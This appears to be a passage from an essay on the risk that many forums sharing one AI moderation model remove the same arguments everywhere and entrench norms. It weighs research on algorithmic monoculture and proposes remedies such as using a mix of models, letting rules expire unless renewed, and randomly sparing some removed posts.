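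Suppose 1,000 forums each have a moderator with a 0.1 probability of wrongly removing a particular argument. If the moderators decide independently, about 100 forums remove the argument, and it almost never disappears from all of them. If all the forums use one model with the same instructions, there is a 0.1 probability that every forum removes the argument and a 0.9 probability that every forum keeps it. The average number of wrongful removals is 100 in both cases, so both have the same average error rate. With the shared model, over ten such arguments, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one disappears from every forum.

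Real forums would fall somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent received none. If all the employers had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75 percent. These results show that using different models removes only part of the correlation, though they aren't error rates, because some of the rejected applicants were unsuitable.

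In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that using the same algorithm for all hiring doesn't necessarily shut more people out of work. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whichever algorithms the employers use. But they concede that critics of shared algorithms are right if each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, because different algorithms would then create more opportunities. Forums are closer to this second case because they have no fixed number of places for comments, so rejecting one post doesn't free up room for another.

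They are more persuaded by another objection, that a shared algorithm may fail to explore. If a hiring platform stops showing a candidate after a few recruiters scroll past, it collects no more evidence that the candidate was good. Similarly, if every forum removes an argument, nobody finds out how members would have responded to it.

### Replies to the lock-in argument

Supporters of agents can reply that one edit to the shared prompt could restore the argument in all 1,000 forums. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Different prompts might also make forums' decisions less alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports tests in which sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, but the effect of sharing a large general-purpose model depended on how people had adapted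 it.

Moderators can correct a mistake only after somebody notices it. When they decide independently, a member whose argument is removed from one forum can find it in another and ask why the two differ. That comparison is impossible when a shared model removes the argument everywhere, so moderators learn of the mistake only from complaints or by reading the removals.

Communities can choose different models, and the differences that Fasching and Lelkes found suggest that this would sometimes change the outcome. But switching won't remove every blind spot. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that two current models miss hateful statements about women unusually often, as researchers had already found with classifiers from 2021. Forums may also have good reasons to pick the same model, since each can choose the most accurate moderator available with little thought to how many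 others use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), employers can each do best by adopting the more accurate shared algorithm and still hire worse people overall than if they had all used their own.

The most persuasive reply is that people entrench norms too. Wikipedia's rules became harder to change while its human editors were in charge. Human mistakes are also correlated. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A thousand moderators who share a culture would not make independent errors, so the figure of 100 forums makes them look better than they are.

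Still, a human moderator who reads the argument about medication might be convinced by it and leave it up next time. An agent could fairly summarize the same argument and then remove the next copy, because its instructions haven't changed. *Behavior is Not Enough* makes a related contrast between rigid explicit rules and social norms, which people can adapt through ordinary interaction. An agent therefore threatens this kind of gradual change most in a forum where nobody reads what it removes.

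### Keeping norms open to change

One proposal is for the forum to keep every lawful post and let each member choose a filter for what they see. Anyone who wanted to read the argument about medication could then still do so. But many members would probably never change the default filter, and its mistakes would then still affect most of the forum. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also warns that personalising a model only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

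Personal filters work well for swearing, which people can avoid by hiding it, but badly for norms that newcomers need to learn. If the regulars filter out comments that give instructions to people who have relapsed, nobody who objects will see a newcomer's comment, and he will keep giving instructions to whoever still sees his comments.

Forums could also use a variety of models. If the 1,000 forums split evenly among three models with independent errors, the chance of losing the argument everywhere would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing it in at least a third of them would rise to 27 percent, but this tradeoff is worthwhile if the aim is to preserve arguments in at least some forums. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so forums could use different models without accepting worse moderators. In practice,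 the three models' errors would be correlated, which would make the benefit smaller.

A forum could also let each rule lapse after a year unless members vote to renew it, which would put the burden on those who want to keep it. A community with seven rules could manage this, though members may soon renew everything out of habit. The vote would also be a poor test of a rule if the agent had spent the year removing posts that would have made the case against it, so members would need to see a sample of the removed posts before voting.

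The agent could also leave up a small random share of the posts it would otherwise remove. If all 1,000 forums used one model and each spared 5 percent of these posts, an argument that the model wrongly rejected would still appear in about 50 forums. Members' reactions there would provide evidence that is lost when every forum removes the argument. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people will accept this kind of exploration in other fields, because today's users get a worse result for the benefit of later ones. A forum would have to exclude threats and abuse from the posts it spares, and a forum for people in crisis might reasonably refuse to take part.
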